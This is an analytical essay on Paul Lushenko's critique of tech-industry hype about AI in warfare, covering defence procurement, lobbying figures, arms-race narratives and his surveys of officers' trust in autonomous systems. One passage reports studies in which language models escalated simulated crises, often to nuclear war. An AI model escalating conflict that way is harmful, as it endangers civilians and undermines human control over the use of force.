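# Paul Lushenko's critique of tech-industry hype about AI in warfare

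## Who Lushenko is and what he argues

Paul Lushenko is a lieutenant colonel in the US Army and a scholar of international relations who studies drones, artificial intelligence (AI) and what soldiers and the public think of them. Since 2023 he has argued that claims about what AI does in war go beyond the evidence, and since 2024 he has also argued that many of the people promoting those claims stand to profit from them. He and Keith Carter, an associate professor at the US Naval War College, make the argument most fully in *A new military-industrial complex* (2024), an essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine about nuclear weapons and other man-made dangers.

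Lushenko came to the subject through military intelligence. He graduated from West Point and, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, was commissioned as an intelligence officer in 2005. He directed intelligence operations on repeated deployments. On the most recent, according to his author profile at The Conversation, he was the senior intelligence officer for the joint special operations task force in Afghanistan. He holds a doctorate in international relations from Cornell and has taught at the Army War College in Carlisle, Pennsylvania, which educates the officers from whom the Army will choose its future generals. His books on military technology are more about drones than AI. He co-edited *Drones and Global Order* (2022) and co-wrote *The Legitimacy of Drone Warfare* (2024), a study of public perceptions.

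In July 2026 War Room, the Army War College's online journal, listed Lushenko as chief strategist of Joint Interagency Task Force 401 and an adjunct professor at the college, though some other biographies call him an assistant professor. The task force is part of the Pentagon's effort to stop hostile drones. Osborn's *Pentagon's Joint C-UAS University Fast-Tracks Drone War Lessons From Ukraine* lists AI-enabled targeting among the counter-drone tools now used in Ukraine and the Middle East, so Lushenko works close to the technology whose promoters he criticises.

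Lushenko's views are his own, not the Army's. West Point's Modern War Institute, which has published him since 2016, prints a standing notice to that effect with Lushenko, Raman and Kreps's *How to Avoid Civilian Casualties During Drone Strikes* (2022) and its other articles. Readers have nonetheless been tempted to treat him as a spokesman. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, took the 2024 essay as a sign that dissatisfaction with military AI was simmering inside the armed forces, but an essay by two people who teach at war colleges is weak evidence of that.

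Lushenko (2023) reported a survey experiment in *AI and the future of warfare*, which the Bulletin published on 29 November 2023. He gave US officers randomly assigned scenarios about military AI and compared their answers. Most of the article concerns whether officers trust the technology, but towards the end he discusses the "hype" around it and tells military leaders to temper their expectations. The essay with Carter followed in October 2024. Another article, "Trust But Verify", on the uneasy partnership between US troops and AI, is in *The Autonomy Papers* (2026), a printed collection of articles from the Modern War Institute's website.

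His later work covers related questions. Dong, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) discuss the regulation of military AI, and Lushenko ran a further experiment on what makes officers trust AI during an escalating crisis. His author page at War on the Rocks, a widely read defence site, listed only two items in June 2026: a January 2024 article with Caitlin Lee on countering drones, and a May 2026 podcast on dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. His case against hype therefore rests mainly on two Bulletin essays for general readers.

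### The case he opposes

The optimistic view of military AI is that it shortens the sensor-to-shooter timeline, the interval between detecting a target and attacking it. Drones, satellites and radars collect far more data than human analysts can read, and an algorithm can sift that data and give a commander targeting options sooner than the enemy's staff can do the same. The faster side shoots first, keeps more of its own forces alive and leaves its opponent less time and room to manoeuvre. This advantage is a convenience against a weak enemy, but it might decide a war against China or Russia, whose weapons are on a par with American ones. Lushenko and Carter report that scholars have even called AI the "sine qua non" of victory between equals.

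Lushenko accepts a good deal of this. In the 2023 essay, he agreed that AI can shorten the timeline significantly. He quoted the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who described the picture of combat behind the idea as a game "won by destroying more enemies while preserving more friendlies." But Lushenko disputes that winning this game leads to winning the war. He called the effect of the new technology on strategic outcomes "at best dubious" and wrote that strategic success still depends on a country's will to sacrifice soldiers' lives and spend taxpayers' money on its political aims.

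Lushenko's argument draws on an old distinction in military thought between the character of war and its nature. The character of war is how people fight, and it changes with weapons, politics and economics. Most theorists hold that its nature, a violent contest of political wills, does not change. Lushenko accepts that AI is altering the character of war, but he thinks it "more an evolution than a revolution", since armies have always used new technology to see further, protect their troops and extend the range of their fire.

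Lushenko and Carter trace the optimistic view to official policy, which they say codified it in the US military's "third offset" strategy. The Pentagon uses "offset" to mean a technological lead that makes up for an enemy's advantage in numbers. In the 1950s the United States relied on nuclear weapons to offset larger Soviet armies. From the 1970s it relied on precision-guided weapons, stealth aircraft and better sensors. By the 2010s China and Russia had precision weapons too. In November 2014 the defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced a search for a third offset. His deputy, Robert Work, built it around AI, autonomous systems and "human-machine teaming", in which software sorts information quickly and people make the judgments.

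"Codified" is a little strong. Work's version gave people a larger part than the phrase suggests, and the Pentagon had largely dropped the label by the end of that decade. But the underlying bet survived. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes Emil Michael, under secretary for research and engineering at what is now the Department of War, pressing for rapid adoption of AI across the department, arguing that it has used too little so far.

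Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, makes the case for AI in warfare most confidently. In an interview for Noema's *The Warfare Of The Future Is Already Here*, he said that the advantage lies in joining sensors, software and weapons in a single system that lets an army "see, decide, communicate, strike, survive and update faster than your adversary." He expects every weapon to have AI behind it and the order of battle to reverse, with robots going in first to absorb fire and humans last. Schmidt has also called the war in Ukraine one of the largest revolutions in military affairs in history, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026), and has founded a military start-up, Perennial Autonomy.

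This claim is broader than the one about the sensor-to-shooter timeline. An army that survives better and updates its software faster than its enemy has an advantage even if it doesn't fire any sooner, so Lushenko's doubts about speed do not refute Schmidt's case on their own.

### Automation, autonomy and the loop

Lushenko and Carter distinguish between automation, autonomy and AI, and think part of the trouble is that people use the terms interchangeably. They define automation as handing routine tasks to machines under overall human oversight, as when software reorders military supplies that have run low. Autonomy concerns how much oversight people keep over what the machine does. They describe both as functions that follow set protocols and largely leave humans in charge.

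AI ordinarily means software that does things that normally take human intelligence, such as recognising a vehicle in an image or proposing a plan. A system can use AI and have very little autonomy, as with decision-support systems, which analyse data and propose targets or plans for people to decide on. Autonomy can also exist with hardly any AI. *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars*, published in The Conversation, gives the naval mine as an example of a long-accepted weapon that leaves the human out of the decision to fire. A report that an army "used AI" in a strike may thus describe anything from a ranked list on an officer's screen to a drone that picked its own target, and these support very different conclusions about the future of war.

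Lushenko and Carter's terms for human oversight need some care, because they appear to have swapped two of them.

| Term | Lushenko and Carter's meaning | Usual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | People delegate certain decisions to the machine in advance | A person makes the final decision to use force |
| On the loop | People keep ultimate control, as with the MQ-9 Reaper drone | The system acts once activated, while a person supervises and can step in |
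| Off the loop | The machine identifies, tracks and attacks targets on its own | The same |

"In the loop" and "on the loop" have well-established meanings. Writers in War Room use "in the loop" for a system that advises while people make the final decision about using force. The article in The Conversation uses "on the loop" for weapons such as Phalanx, a ship's gun that has to fire at incoming missiles faster than a sailor could approve each shot. The Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021) objects that policymakers adopted the term precisely to put more distance between people and machines.

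The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 makes the same distinction in different terms. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets an operator has selected, which corresponds to "in the loop". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects targets itself while an operator watches and can intervene, which corresponds to "on the loop". A lethal autonomous weapon system, or "killer robot", selects and attacks targets without further human decision.

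By that standard, the Reaper is an "in the loop" system, since its crew chooses what to hit. Lushenko correctly described the drone in 2023 as a semi-autonomous system whose targeting decisions humans still make, so the mistake seems to be one of labeling and doesn't weaken the argument. But the label can still mislead readers. When Lushenko and Carter mention the debate over "in the loop" arrangements for nuclear command and control, they mean arrangements in which people have already delegated some decisions to machines. Readers who take the phrase in its normal sense will find the passage reassuring when it should worry them.

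### The 2024 thesis

Lushenko and Carter mainly argue that the optimistic case misleads the people who equip, train and command armies. They call the outcome a "primrose path of AI-enabled warfare", an appealing course that ends badly, and give three connected reasons why armed forces have started down it. First, defence procurement has come to depend on commercial technology firms, which they call a new military-industrial complex. Second, this dependence and the narrative of a global AI arms race reinforce each other, and that narrative encourages scholars to overlook the ethical questions. Third, analysts assume that soldiers will trust AI, although human-machine teaming cannot work without that trust and nobody can guarantee it.

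They sharply criticize the industry, writing that the debate is "largely driven by 'tech bros'" and other entrepreneurs who stand to profit. They say these people have little or no operational experience and use their business success to get a hearing in journals, at security conferences and at leading universities.

The complaint about experience is weaker than it looks, because many people who have commanded troops evidently believe some version of what the entrepreneurs believe. Lushenko's own 2023 essay quotes US military leaders who see a "seismic change in the character of war", and credits the term "hyperwar" to John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general. Lushenko and Carter also attribute the boldest claim in their opening pages, that AI is indispensable against an equal adversary, to "scholars" rather than the industry. They need to explain how academics and military leaders came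 to believe a Silicon Valley sales pitch, and they try to do so with their account of procurement and the arms race.

Their criticism of the evidence is the better part of the essay, and it does not depend on who is making it. They say that analysts who write about AI in Gaza, Libya and Ukraine pick a few debatable examples, inflate the effects, generalise from them about future wars, and confuse the technology with the organisational improvements that accompany it. Suppose an army adopts a targeting program and at the same time puts its intelligence analysts and gunners on one shared network. If it then strikes faster, a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the program's effect from the network's.

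They instead expect AI to have more modest effects. Judging from Israeli and American use of decision-support systems in Gaza and Ukraine, they think it will probably streamline staff work, above all in intelligence and manoeuvre. Commanders would get a clearer picture of the battlefield, need fewer people to produce it, and draw up possible courses of action faster. They also expect AI to help with "cognitive warfare", roughly the effort to shape what an enemy or a population believes.

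This puts them closer to their opponents than their tone suggests, because drawing up courses of action faster is one way an army shortens the time between finding a target and hitting it. Both sides expect AI to save time, but they disagree about how much that helps once the enemy adapts and politics interferes.

Lushenko and Carter allow that they could be wrong about the future. They concede that lethal autonomous weapons may "someday dramatically alter war", and they deny that AI will have the revolutionary effects its proponents claim, but add "at least not now". They were judging the systems and wars of October 2024, when they wrote this, and what armies have fielded since can be evidence against their judgment.

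Of their three reasons, the one about trust bears directly on whether the optimists are right. If soldiers do not trust a system, they may ignore it or switch it off, and then it will not deliver what its makers promised. The points about procurement and the arms race explain why people might exaggerate, but they cannot show that anyone has. Schmidt's drones may perform exactly as he says, whatever he earns from them. A financial interest is a reason to check a claim more carefully, and the strength of that reason depends on how much money is at stake and who receives it.

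## Who profits: the argument from money and incentives

The first two of Lushenko and Carter's reasons reinforce each other. Entrepreneurs use their business reputations to promote equipping armies through commercial firms, and the Pentagon adopts this approach and comes to depend on those firms. Fear of falling behind China justifies buying quickly, which then looks like proof of an arms race. The new procurement system can therefore be both "cause and effect" of the arms-race story, which Lushenko and Carter also blame for scholars' neglect of ethics. Their phrase "new military-industrial complex" echoes Dwight Eisenhower's 1961 warning about the combined influence of the armed forces and arms makers.

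Companies that sell military AI also promote it to the public and policymakers. In April 2025 Palmer Luckey, the founder of the autonomous-weapons maker Anduril, gave a TED talk that asked the audience to imagine a Chinese surprise attack on Taiwan. In his first version the United States runs short of weapons and fails, while in his second, fleets of AI-driven systems running on Anduril's Lattice software beat back the invasion. *Demonstrating the Future of War* (Vanderborght and Nadibaidze, 2025) examines such performances along with promotional videos from Anduril and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies. It finds that the companies present military AI as both the only way to win the next war and a moral duty, and that the videos leave out civilians. The New Republic's *A.I. Won't Transform War. It'll Only Make Venture Capitalists Richer* describes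 a 2024 AI exposition in Washington that Palantir sponsored and policymakers attended.

The complaint about inexperience fits the founders better than their firms. Anduril's chief strategy officer, Christian Brose, used to run the staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee. In a 2020 book he described watching service members juggle a dozen chat windows and copy information by hand between machines, which he could see was slow without having fought in a war.

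### How much money

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists returned to the subject in July 2026 with *The rise of the military-technology complex*, an investigation by the journalist Bernice Yeung. She picked nine well-known AI firms that had recently won awards from the Pentagon's AI office or owned a large stake in a company that had. The government earmarked more than $5.8 billion for their defence work in the last fiscal year, about 0.6 per cent of a Pentagon budget of nearly $1 trillion. The sum appears to cover all the work these firms do for the department, AI or otherwise, and it leaves out every other supplier, so it is not a total for military AI.

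Toh and Ayoub (2026) compared the newcomers with the traditional contractors in *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center for Justice at New York University. The last column below divides their lobbying figures by their revenue figures.

| Company | Defence revenue, fiscal 2025 | Lobbying, 2025 | Lobbying per $1,000 of defence revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | $76 billion | $11.7 million | $0.15 |
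| RTX (formerly Raytheon) | $35 billion | $10.6 million | $0.30 |
| Anduril | $912 million | $1.7 million | $1.86 |
| Palantir | $903 million | $4.4 million | $4.87 |

Palantir and Anduril also sell to other parts of the government, so some of their lobbying is unrelated to defence. Even so, they spend heavily on influence for their size. They are still small next to the older contractors, and Lockheed Martin alone takes in about forty times their combined defence revenue.

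The entrepreneurs stand to gain more than today's contracts suggest, because investors are paying for growth. Toh and Ayoub calculate that between 2016 and 2025 Palantir's defence revenue typically rose 54 per cent a year and Anduril's 143 per cent. A 2026 funding round valued Anduril at $60 billion, about 66 times its defence revenue. In February 2026 the stock market valued Palantir, which also has many civilian customers, at $324 billion, more than four of the five largest traditional contractors. The owners of such companies get richer when investors come to believe that AI will decide the next war, well before the Pentagon buys anything or a soldier uses it. Lushenko and Carter are right that these people "stand to profit immensely", and could have put the point more strongly.

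### Contracts with fewer rules

Much of the change in procurement has come through a type of contract called an Other Transaction Authority agreement, or OT. Ordinary federal contracts come with rules about open competition, how suppliers justify their prices and how losing bidders can protest. Most of those rules do not apply to an OT, and the two sides can negotiate almost everything, including who owns the intellectual property. NASA first used these agreements in the 1950s. Congress gave the Pentagon a pilot version in 1989 to develop prototypes with universities and other organisations that did not normally do defence work.

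An amendment to the 2016 defence authorisation act made OTs far more valuable by letting the Pentagon move a successful prototype straight into production without a second competition. Officials often pair OTs with a quick selection process. The Pentagon describes a problem, companies pitch solutions in white papers, slides and video demonstrations, and officials choose one or more to build a prototype. This gives an advantage to firms that are good at demonstrations.

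OT spending rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, and in 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made OTs one of two default ways of buying software. The industry had asked for wider use of OTs. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, urged the Senate in 2023 to make the Pentagon more comfortable with them, and Eric Schmidt recommended them in 2019 as chair of a Pentagon advisory board.

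Frank Kendall, who ran Pentagon acquisition under Barack Obama and encouraged some use of OTs, told Yeung that they were well suited to sweetheart deals and could leave the government unable to hold a contractor accountable. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2021 and 2022 that the department did not know how many OTs it had, what they were worth or which had gone into production. In September 2025, Congress's auditors found that the records were still poor.

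The Army used an other transaction (OT) agreement to have Microsoft develop an augmented-reality headset for soldiers, in a deal worth up to $22 billion. Auditors found in 2022 that officials had not set basic measures of whether soldiers could comfortably wear it. By 2023 the programme had cost about $1.5 billion, and most soldiers who tried the headset reported at least one physical impairment. Anduril took over the project in 2025.

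But the growth in OTs is a poor measure of how much Silicon Valley has earned. Toh and Ayoub report that most of the money has gone to traditional contractors, because the legal definition of a "nontraditional" supplier is loose enough to include them. Production orders, the most lucrative part for suppliers, came to only $2.2 billion in 2024.

There is better evidence that the Pentagon depends on its suppliers. A 2022 review by its Silicon Valley office, the Defense Innovation Unit, found that the department lacked the staff and tools to check whether AI contractors followed its ethical principles, and that it was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor." In 2025 the Army combined 75 contracts with Palantir into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Other suppliers, including the drone maker Shield AI, build on Palantir's technology, which makes Palantir harder to replace.

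The Pentagon has found some firms easier to replace than others. In early 2026 its agreement with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, collapsed in a dispute over whether the company could forbid certain uses of them. OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI soon made their own deals, as Fortune (2026) reported. After Google left Project Maven, an early programme for analysing drone footage, in 2018, other companies carried on the work. So the Pentagon depends more on the industry as a whole than on most of the firms in it.

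### Executives in uniform

In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its Reserve, the rank Lushenko holds after two decades of service. According to MeriTalk, they are Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI. Their task is to guide the Army's AI strategy and advise soldiers on using the technology.

The Army says the four tech executives it commissioned as senior officers joined out of patriotism and will have no part in its contracts with private companies. But they have not agreed to recuse themselves from their employers' dealings with the Defense Department, according to Military.com's *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025). Michael Obadal, a former Anduril director who became under secretary of the Army that September, accepted stricter terms,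 promising to give up his Anduril stock and stay out of most decisions affecting the company. The Democracy Defenders Fund, a political action committee, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate the four commissions.

Hegseth went further in September 2026, when he gave Musk, Luckey and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich 120 days to map the future of warfare (Stanciuc, 2026, *Project Meridian*). McQue and Bowman (2026) point out in *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* that Musk's SpaceX and Luckey's Anduril could benefit from the study's recommendations on autonomous weapons. Lushenko and Carter's essay pictured entrepreneurs reaching the Pentagon through opinion articles and conference talks, but the Pentagon is now commissioning predictions from them.

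Access like this gives a seller the chance to shape what the military buys, but it does not show that hype caused the purchases. Senior officials wanted the technology before Luckey founded Anduril in 2017. Hagel announced the third offset in 2014, and in April 2015 his successor, Ash Carter, went to Stanford to court a technology industry that showed little interest. A Pentagon procurement specialist later recalled that, in Silicon Valley, the department was "not even an important minority buyer." The war in Ukraine then gave officials their own reasons to want drones.

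Schmidt is the best case for the view that people with a financial stake in AI changed policy. He chaired a national commission on AI that called for more military spending on the technology, while his venture capital firm was investing in AI start-ups. Congress wrote more than 100 of the commission's recommendations into law in 2021. Both parties supported them, so Congress might have done much the same if someone else had chaired the commission.

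### Is there an arms race?

Paul Scharre rejects the arms-race story, though he believes AI will transform war. He served as an Army Ranger in Iraq and Afghanistan, led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, and now works at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that the rivalry between the United States and China is "clearly not an arms race" in the academic sense of two countries driving each other's military spending above normal levels. He cited a Bloomberg estimate, then a couple of years old, that AI accounted for about 1 per cent of the US defence budget.

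Scharre calls the rivalry a competition in adoption. Both countries have access to roughly the same technology, and he thinks the US military is five to ten years behind the frontier in using it, so American laboratories' lead of six or twelve months matters little. He attributes the lag to slow-moving institutions, since militaries resist new ways of fighting, as the cavalry resisted tanks, and must reorganise before a new technology helps them much.

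His 1 per cent figure supports one of Lushenko and Carter's arguments and weakens another. They argued that the story of a race distorts policy, without ever saying that the race was real, and low spending makes the story look exaggerated. But low spending also means that the procurement system they warned about was still small.

The estimate is probably out of date. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems for fiscal 2026, about 1.3 per cent of its budget. In April 2026 it requested $54.6 billion for a single office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from $225.9 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). That would be 3.6 per cent of a $1.5 trillion request. Much of the money would buy things other than AI, since officials told DefenseScoop (2026) and other reporters that it would cover drones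 and supply lines as well as autonomy. Most of it also depended on reconciliation, a special budget procedure, an approach Breaking Defense (2026) called a "bet".

Spending on that scale would be above normal, but it would be an arms race in Scharre's sense only if Chinese spending had prompted it. The Pentagon's acting comptroller justified the request by saying that drones were "rapidly reshaping the modern battlefield", which sounds more like a lesson from Ukraine than a response to China.

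The pressure to hurry remains even if the rivalry is called a competition in adoption. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires adopting leading models within 30 days of their release. War on the Rocks reports that the strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing and contracting requirements not set by statute.

The industry talks about ethics as a reason to go faster. Luckey told his TED audience that the ethical implications were serious, then warned, "If the United States doesn't lead in this space, authoritarian regimes will." Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says the arms-race story benefits companies by helping them avoid safety scrutiny of military AI. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) similarly argues that AI developers have used a "purported AI arms race" to justify accepting more risk.

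Lushenko and Carter direct this complaint at scholars. This is odd because scholars have written much of the criticism of military AI. The complaint applies better to officials. In 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit removed its responsible-AI guidelines from its website. Officers may be susceptible too, because Lushenko's surveys link belief in an arms race with greater trust in AI.

### Sellers can be right

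A company can profit from a claim that is true. In 2016 Palantir sued the Army, arguing that it had ignored a law requiring it to consider commercial products before developing its own. Palantir wanted the contract, but a federal court agreed that the Army had ignored the law. Older contractors such as Lockheed Martin have interests too. Lockheed would lose a great deal if cheap drones replaced fighter jets, but we can't infer from this whether they will.

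Sankar's case for faster procurement should also be judged on its evidence. He says that excessive regulation and bureaucracy are why "the West has empirically lost deterrence" against China. Many people with no financial stake agree that the Pentagon buys too slowly. Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, made the same complaint in 2001, before Palantir existed. The claim about deterrence is much harder to establish, because China has not invaded Taiwan and rivals can grow bolder for many reasons besides slow procurement.

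Many people who don't sell AI also believe it is important. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), which Scharre's think tank republished, says that "the age of AI warfare is already here." Kendall, who warned about sweetheart deals, also expects armies to adopt any technology that gives them an advantage.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD's AI Balancing Act* (2025) finds exaggeration on both sides. Some companies have marketed language models as ready to replace intelligence analysts immediately, although the models still invent facts and the Pentagon often lacks the clean data they need. Some critics tested off-the-shelf models without adjustment and warned that language models escalate simulated crises, often to nuclear war. In the article's own counter-study, telling a model to "be cautious" significantly reduced the escalation. An army that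 believes the critics too readily could lose to one that adopts AI sooner. Lushenko and Carter give this risk little weight.

We would learn more from testing the products than from examining the sellers' motives. In *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, an Army War College commentary, Wilcox and Pfaff (2025) describe testing a system called Donovan. They found that it lacked the ability to reason about calculations and geography, which matters a good deal in planning an operation. The finding covers only one product as of 2025, but it is direct evidence that a tool offered to the Army fell short.

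The Council's article therefore recommends that the Pentagon build its own team to check vendors' claims. Hegseth, by contrast, has halved the staff of the office that oversees operational testing of major weapons. This makes the Pentagon's dependence on vendors the strongest part of Lushenko and Carter's argument about money. It holds even if every entrepreneur is sincere, because a buyer that leaves testing to the seller has no good way to tell a sound claim from hype.

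## What officers trust: the survey experiments

Lushenko's doubts about whether soldiers will trust AI rest mainly on two survey experiments he ran in October 2023 among officers at the Army War College and the Naval War College. In one, he compared four kinds of AI-enabled warfare. In the other, he split a military AI system into nine features and tested which ones raise or lower trust. Lushenko defines trust as the belief that a technology will reliably perform as expected in pursuit of shared goals.

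### Four kinds of AI-enabled warfare

In his 2023 essay for the Bulletin, Lushenko sorted military AI by whether it helps with tactical or strategic decisions and by whether people or machines do the overseeing.

| Type | Decisions | Oversight | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | Tactical | Human | AI helps find an enemy arms cache, and an officer decides whether to destroy it |
| Minotaur | Tactical | Machine | AI directs a patrol of soldiers on the ground |
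| Mosaic | Strategic | Human | AI forecasts the enemy's next moves, and commanders choose the strategy |
| AI-general, or "singleton" | Strategic | Machine | AI sets the direction of the whole war |

Paul Scharre coined the term "centaur warfighting", after the creature with a human head and a horse's body. The minotaur has a bull's head and a man's body, so it represents warfighting in which the machine does the thinking.

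Each officer read one randomly assigned scenario, either one of these four or a baseline that did not specify the level or the oversight. The officers then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from one to five. Because the assignment was random, differences between the groups' answers should come from the scenarios.

Average trust was 18.8 per cent lower than in the baseline group for AI-general warfare and 10.5 per cent lower for mosaic warfare, and both differences were statistically significant. Lushenko also estimated how much each scenario changed the probability that an officer would trust the technology, and only AI-general warfare had a significant effect. Support for AI-general warfare was also significantly lower, by 18.3 per cent. Support for minotaur warfare differed from the baseline by only about 6.5 per cent and was the highest of the four.

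Mosaic and AI-general warfare differ only in whether people or machines oversee operations, so the gap in trust between them suggests that officers want people in charge of strategy. But Lushenko reports tests that compare each group only with the baseline, and some of the gap may be chance. Trust also fell for mosaic warfare, in which people keep control, so human oversight did not remove the officers' doubts.

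The essay does not give the number of officers who took part. The other survey, conducted at the same colleges in the same month, received nearly 100 usable responses. If this one received about as many, each of its five groups had roughly twenty officers. With a baseline average near the middle of the scale, a shift of 6.5 per cent would then be equivalent to two officers each moving two points, which is little evidence for a claim about minotaur warfare.

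### The trust paradox

Officers supported minotaur warfare significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko calls this a "trust paradox", a phrase from a 2023 study of the American public that he wrote with Sarah Kreps and two other researchers. He suggests that officers may feel obliged to embrace ways of fighting that go against their own preferences. In a 2024 Army War College podcast with Sparrow and Henschke, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, he said that senior officers have been "enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust" because the top brass describe AI as game-changing. If so, hype has already influenced at least what officers will endorse.

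The Australian National University's *Military and Public Attitudes for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* (2026), an announcement of a talk by Lushenko, gives a less troubling explanation, attributing the paradox partly to the benefits people expect from AI. The 2023 essay also suggests that officers backed minotaur warfare because they expected it to shorten the sensor-to-shooter timeline. An officer may reasonably want the Army to adopt an unreliable system if it might improve, or if the alternative is to send soldiers. We can't tell from a rating of one to five whether an officer feels pressure from above or has sensibly judged the risk worth taking.

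Lushenko also found that officers trusted military AI more if they thought the United States had a moral obligation to use it abroad, or if they feared losing an AI arms race. Officers with more education trusted it less. He infers that knowledge raises doubts about AI. This is plausible, but education and beliefs were not randomly assigned, so the better-educated officers may have differed in other ways.

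### Nine features of a system

The other survey was a conjoint experiment, which measures how much each feature of something affects people's judgment of the whole. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked officers to imagine a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology against an equal adversary. Each officer read nine such scenarios, and for each one software randomly set the system's platform, purpose, precision and autonomy, how many civilians it killed, how many soldiers it saved, its contribution to the mission, the rules governing it and which other country had adopted it.

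Officers rated their trust from one to five, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Because the features vary independently, the average rating of all the fully autonomous systems can be compared with the average for the partly autonomous ones, and the effects of the other features should roughly cancel out. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko 2024), an earlier account of the same survey, reports more than 800 ratings. As a check, Lushenko showed officers one scenario twice, and their answers agreed 87 per cent of the time.

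Civilian deaths affected officers' trust the most. Officers rated the deadliest systems 0.31 points lower on trust than systems that killed at most two civilians. They marked down any system that killed more than about twenty civilians, however much it helped the mission. One officer wrote that he or she would accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many American soldiers, but not one or two thousand deaths to save a couple of soldiers. Officers also trusted systems more if they saved more soldiers. Lushenko describes this effect as similar in size to that of civilian deaths, though trust depended more on the deaths. Raising a system's contribution to the mission from medium to high added only about 0.05 points.

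Among the technical features, precision had the largest effect. Average trust was 0.70 at maximum precision and 0.59 at moderate precision. It was 0.68 when people and machines shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. Officers also trusted systems with shared control more than manually operated ones, so more human control did not always increase trust. They trusted AI more for collecting intelligence or protecting troops than for strikes, and full autonomy reduced trust more for systems used for strikes.

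Regulation also raised trust. Average trust was 0.67 under international regulation and 0.66 under American regulation. The difference was not significant, so these figures give little reason to think officers cared who wrote the rules. Lushenko nevertheless stresses international rules, as some officers did in their comments.

Neither the platform nor the other country using the technology made a significant difference to officers' trust. Officers who feared an arms race trusted AI more, but learning that China or Russia had adopted a system did not raise their trust in it. One officer reasoned that if China had the technology, it might also have found ways to counter it.

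Officers were less sceptical in this experiment than Lushenko's summaries suggest. On his scale, where 0.5 is the midpoint, fully autonomous systems averaged 0.59, which indicates mild trust and equals about 3.4 on the original scale from one to five. Of the averages he discusses, only the one for the deadliest systems, 0.47, falls below the midpoint. He acknowledges that trust was "still high" even for less precise systems, which is hard to reconcile with his 2024 conclusion that service members "question the merits of human-machine teaming". However, the scenarios may have increased officers' trust by telling them that a system had worked, for example by saving 200 soldiers, which a commander deciding whether to rely on one would not know in advance.

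The journal article presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, but the scenarios concern a technology used by the Army. The 2024 article describes the same answers as attitudes to AI "on the battlefield". Lushenko argues that senior officers probably judge AI in similar ways at every level of war. His other experiment gives some reason to doubt this, since officers in it reacted differently to tactical and strategic uses. He suggests that anyone who disagrees could repeat the survey with scenarios about deterring or ending a war.

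### Cadets and minotaurs

In November 2023 Lushenko gave the conjoint survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares students to become officers. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with systems that misidentified targets more often, especially when those systems contributed the most to the mission. He doesn't attribute this to misplaced optimism, but an army might still worry that its junior officers would tolerate more targeting errors than its senior officers.

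*Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (Lushenko and Sparrow, 2024) challenged the common assumption that young soldiers will simply trust AI. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, introduced the idea of minotaur warfare in an article with another philosopher, Adam Henschke.

Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, argue that machines will increasingly direct soldiers because AI has progressed faster than robotics. Software can already combine drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals to identify targets in near real time, but robots still struggle to cross mud and snow, clear a building or load a ship's weapons. An army that uses machines where they are strongest will therefore have them choose targets and routes while people do the physical work. Amazon's warehouses already run this way. An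 algorithm chooses where to store goods to save time, and workers need a handheld device to find them. Sparrow and Henschke also argue that armies will often have an ethical duty to put AI in command of some battlefield functions if it prevents friendly fire and keeps more soldiers alive.

Lushenko responded by making the minotaur one of his four types and asking officers what they thought of it. In the podcast, he said his work with Sparrow showed that cadets could learn to trust and support minotaur warfare about as much as they already trusted AI for strategic decisions. Lushenko calls minotaur warfare the basis of emerging Army and Navy concepts, but Sparrow and Henschke find that the services' plans for unmanned systems almost always imagine centaurs, with people in charge.

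The warehouse example complicates Lushenko's larger argument. Amazon's pickers follow the device whether or not they trust it, because they cannot do the job otherwise. Soldiers have more room to ignore a machine, and their lives may depend on whether it is right. But they also work under orders. An army could reorganise itself around AI that many of its officers distrust, and the trust paradox suggests that those officers might support the change.

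### What distrust can show

Lushenko's advice to temper expectations of AI rests partly on these results, and he acknowledges some of their limits. He calls the officers a convenience sample, meaning he surveyed the people he could reach, and says they do not represent the US military. The surveys could not reproduce the fear and lack of sleep of a real crisis. The officers also answered in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, and AI has since become far more capable.

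He also calls the sample a "hard test", because experienced field-grade officers may be especially inclined to distrust AI. But that inclination would make the sample an easy test of the claim that officers are sceptical. The cadets' answers suggest that a younger sample would have looked more trusting.

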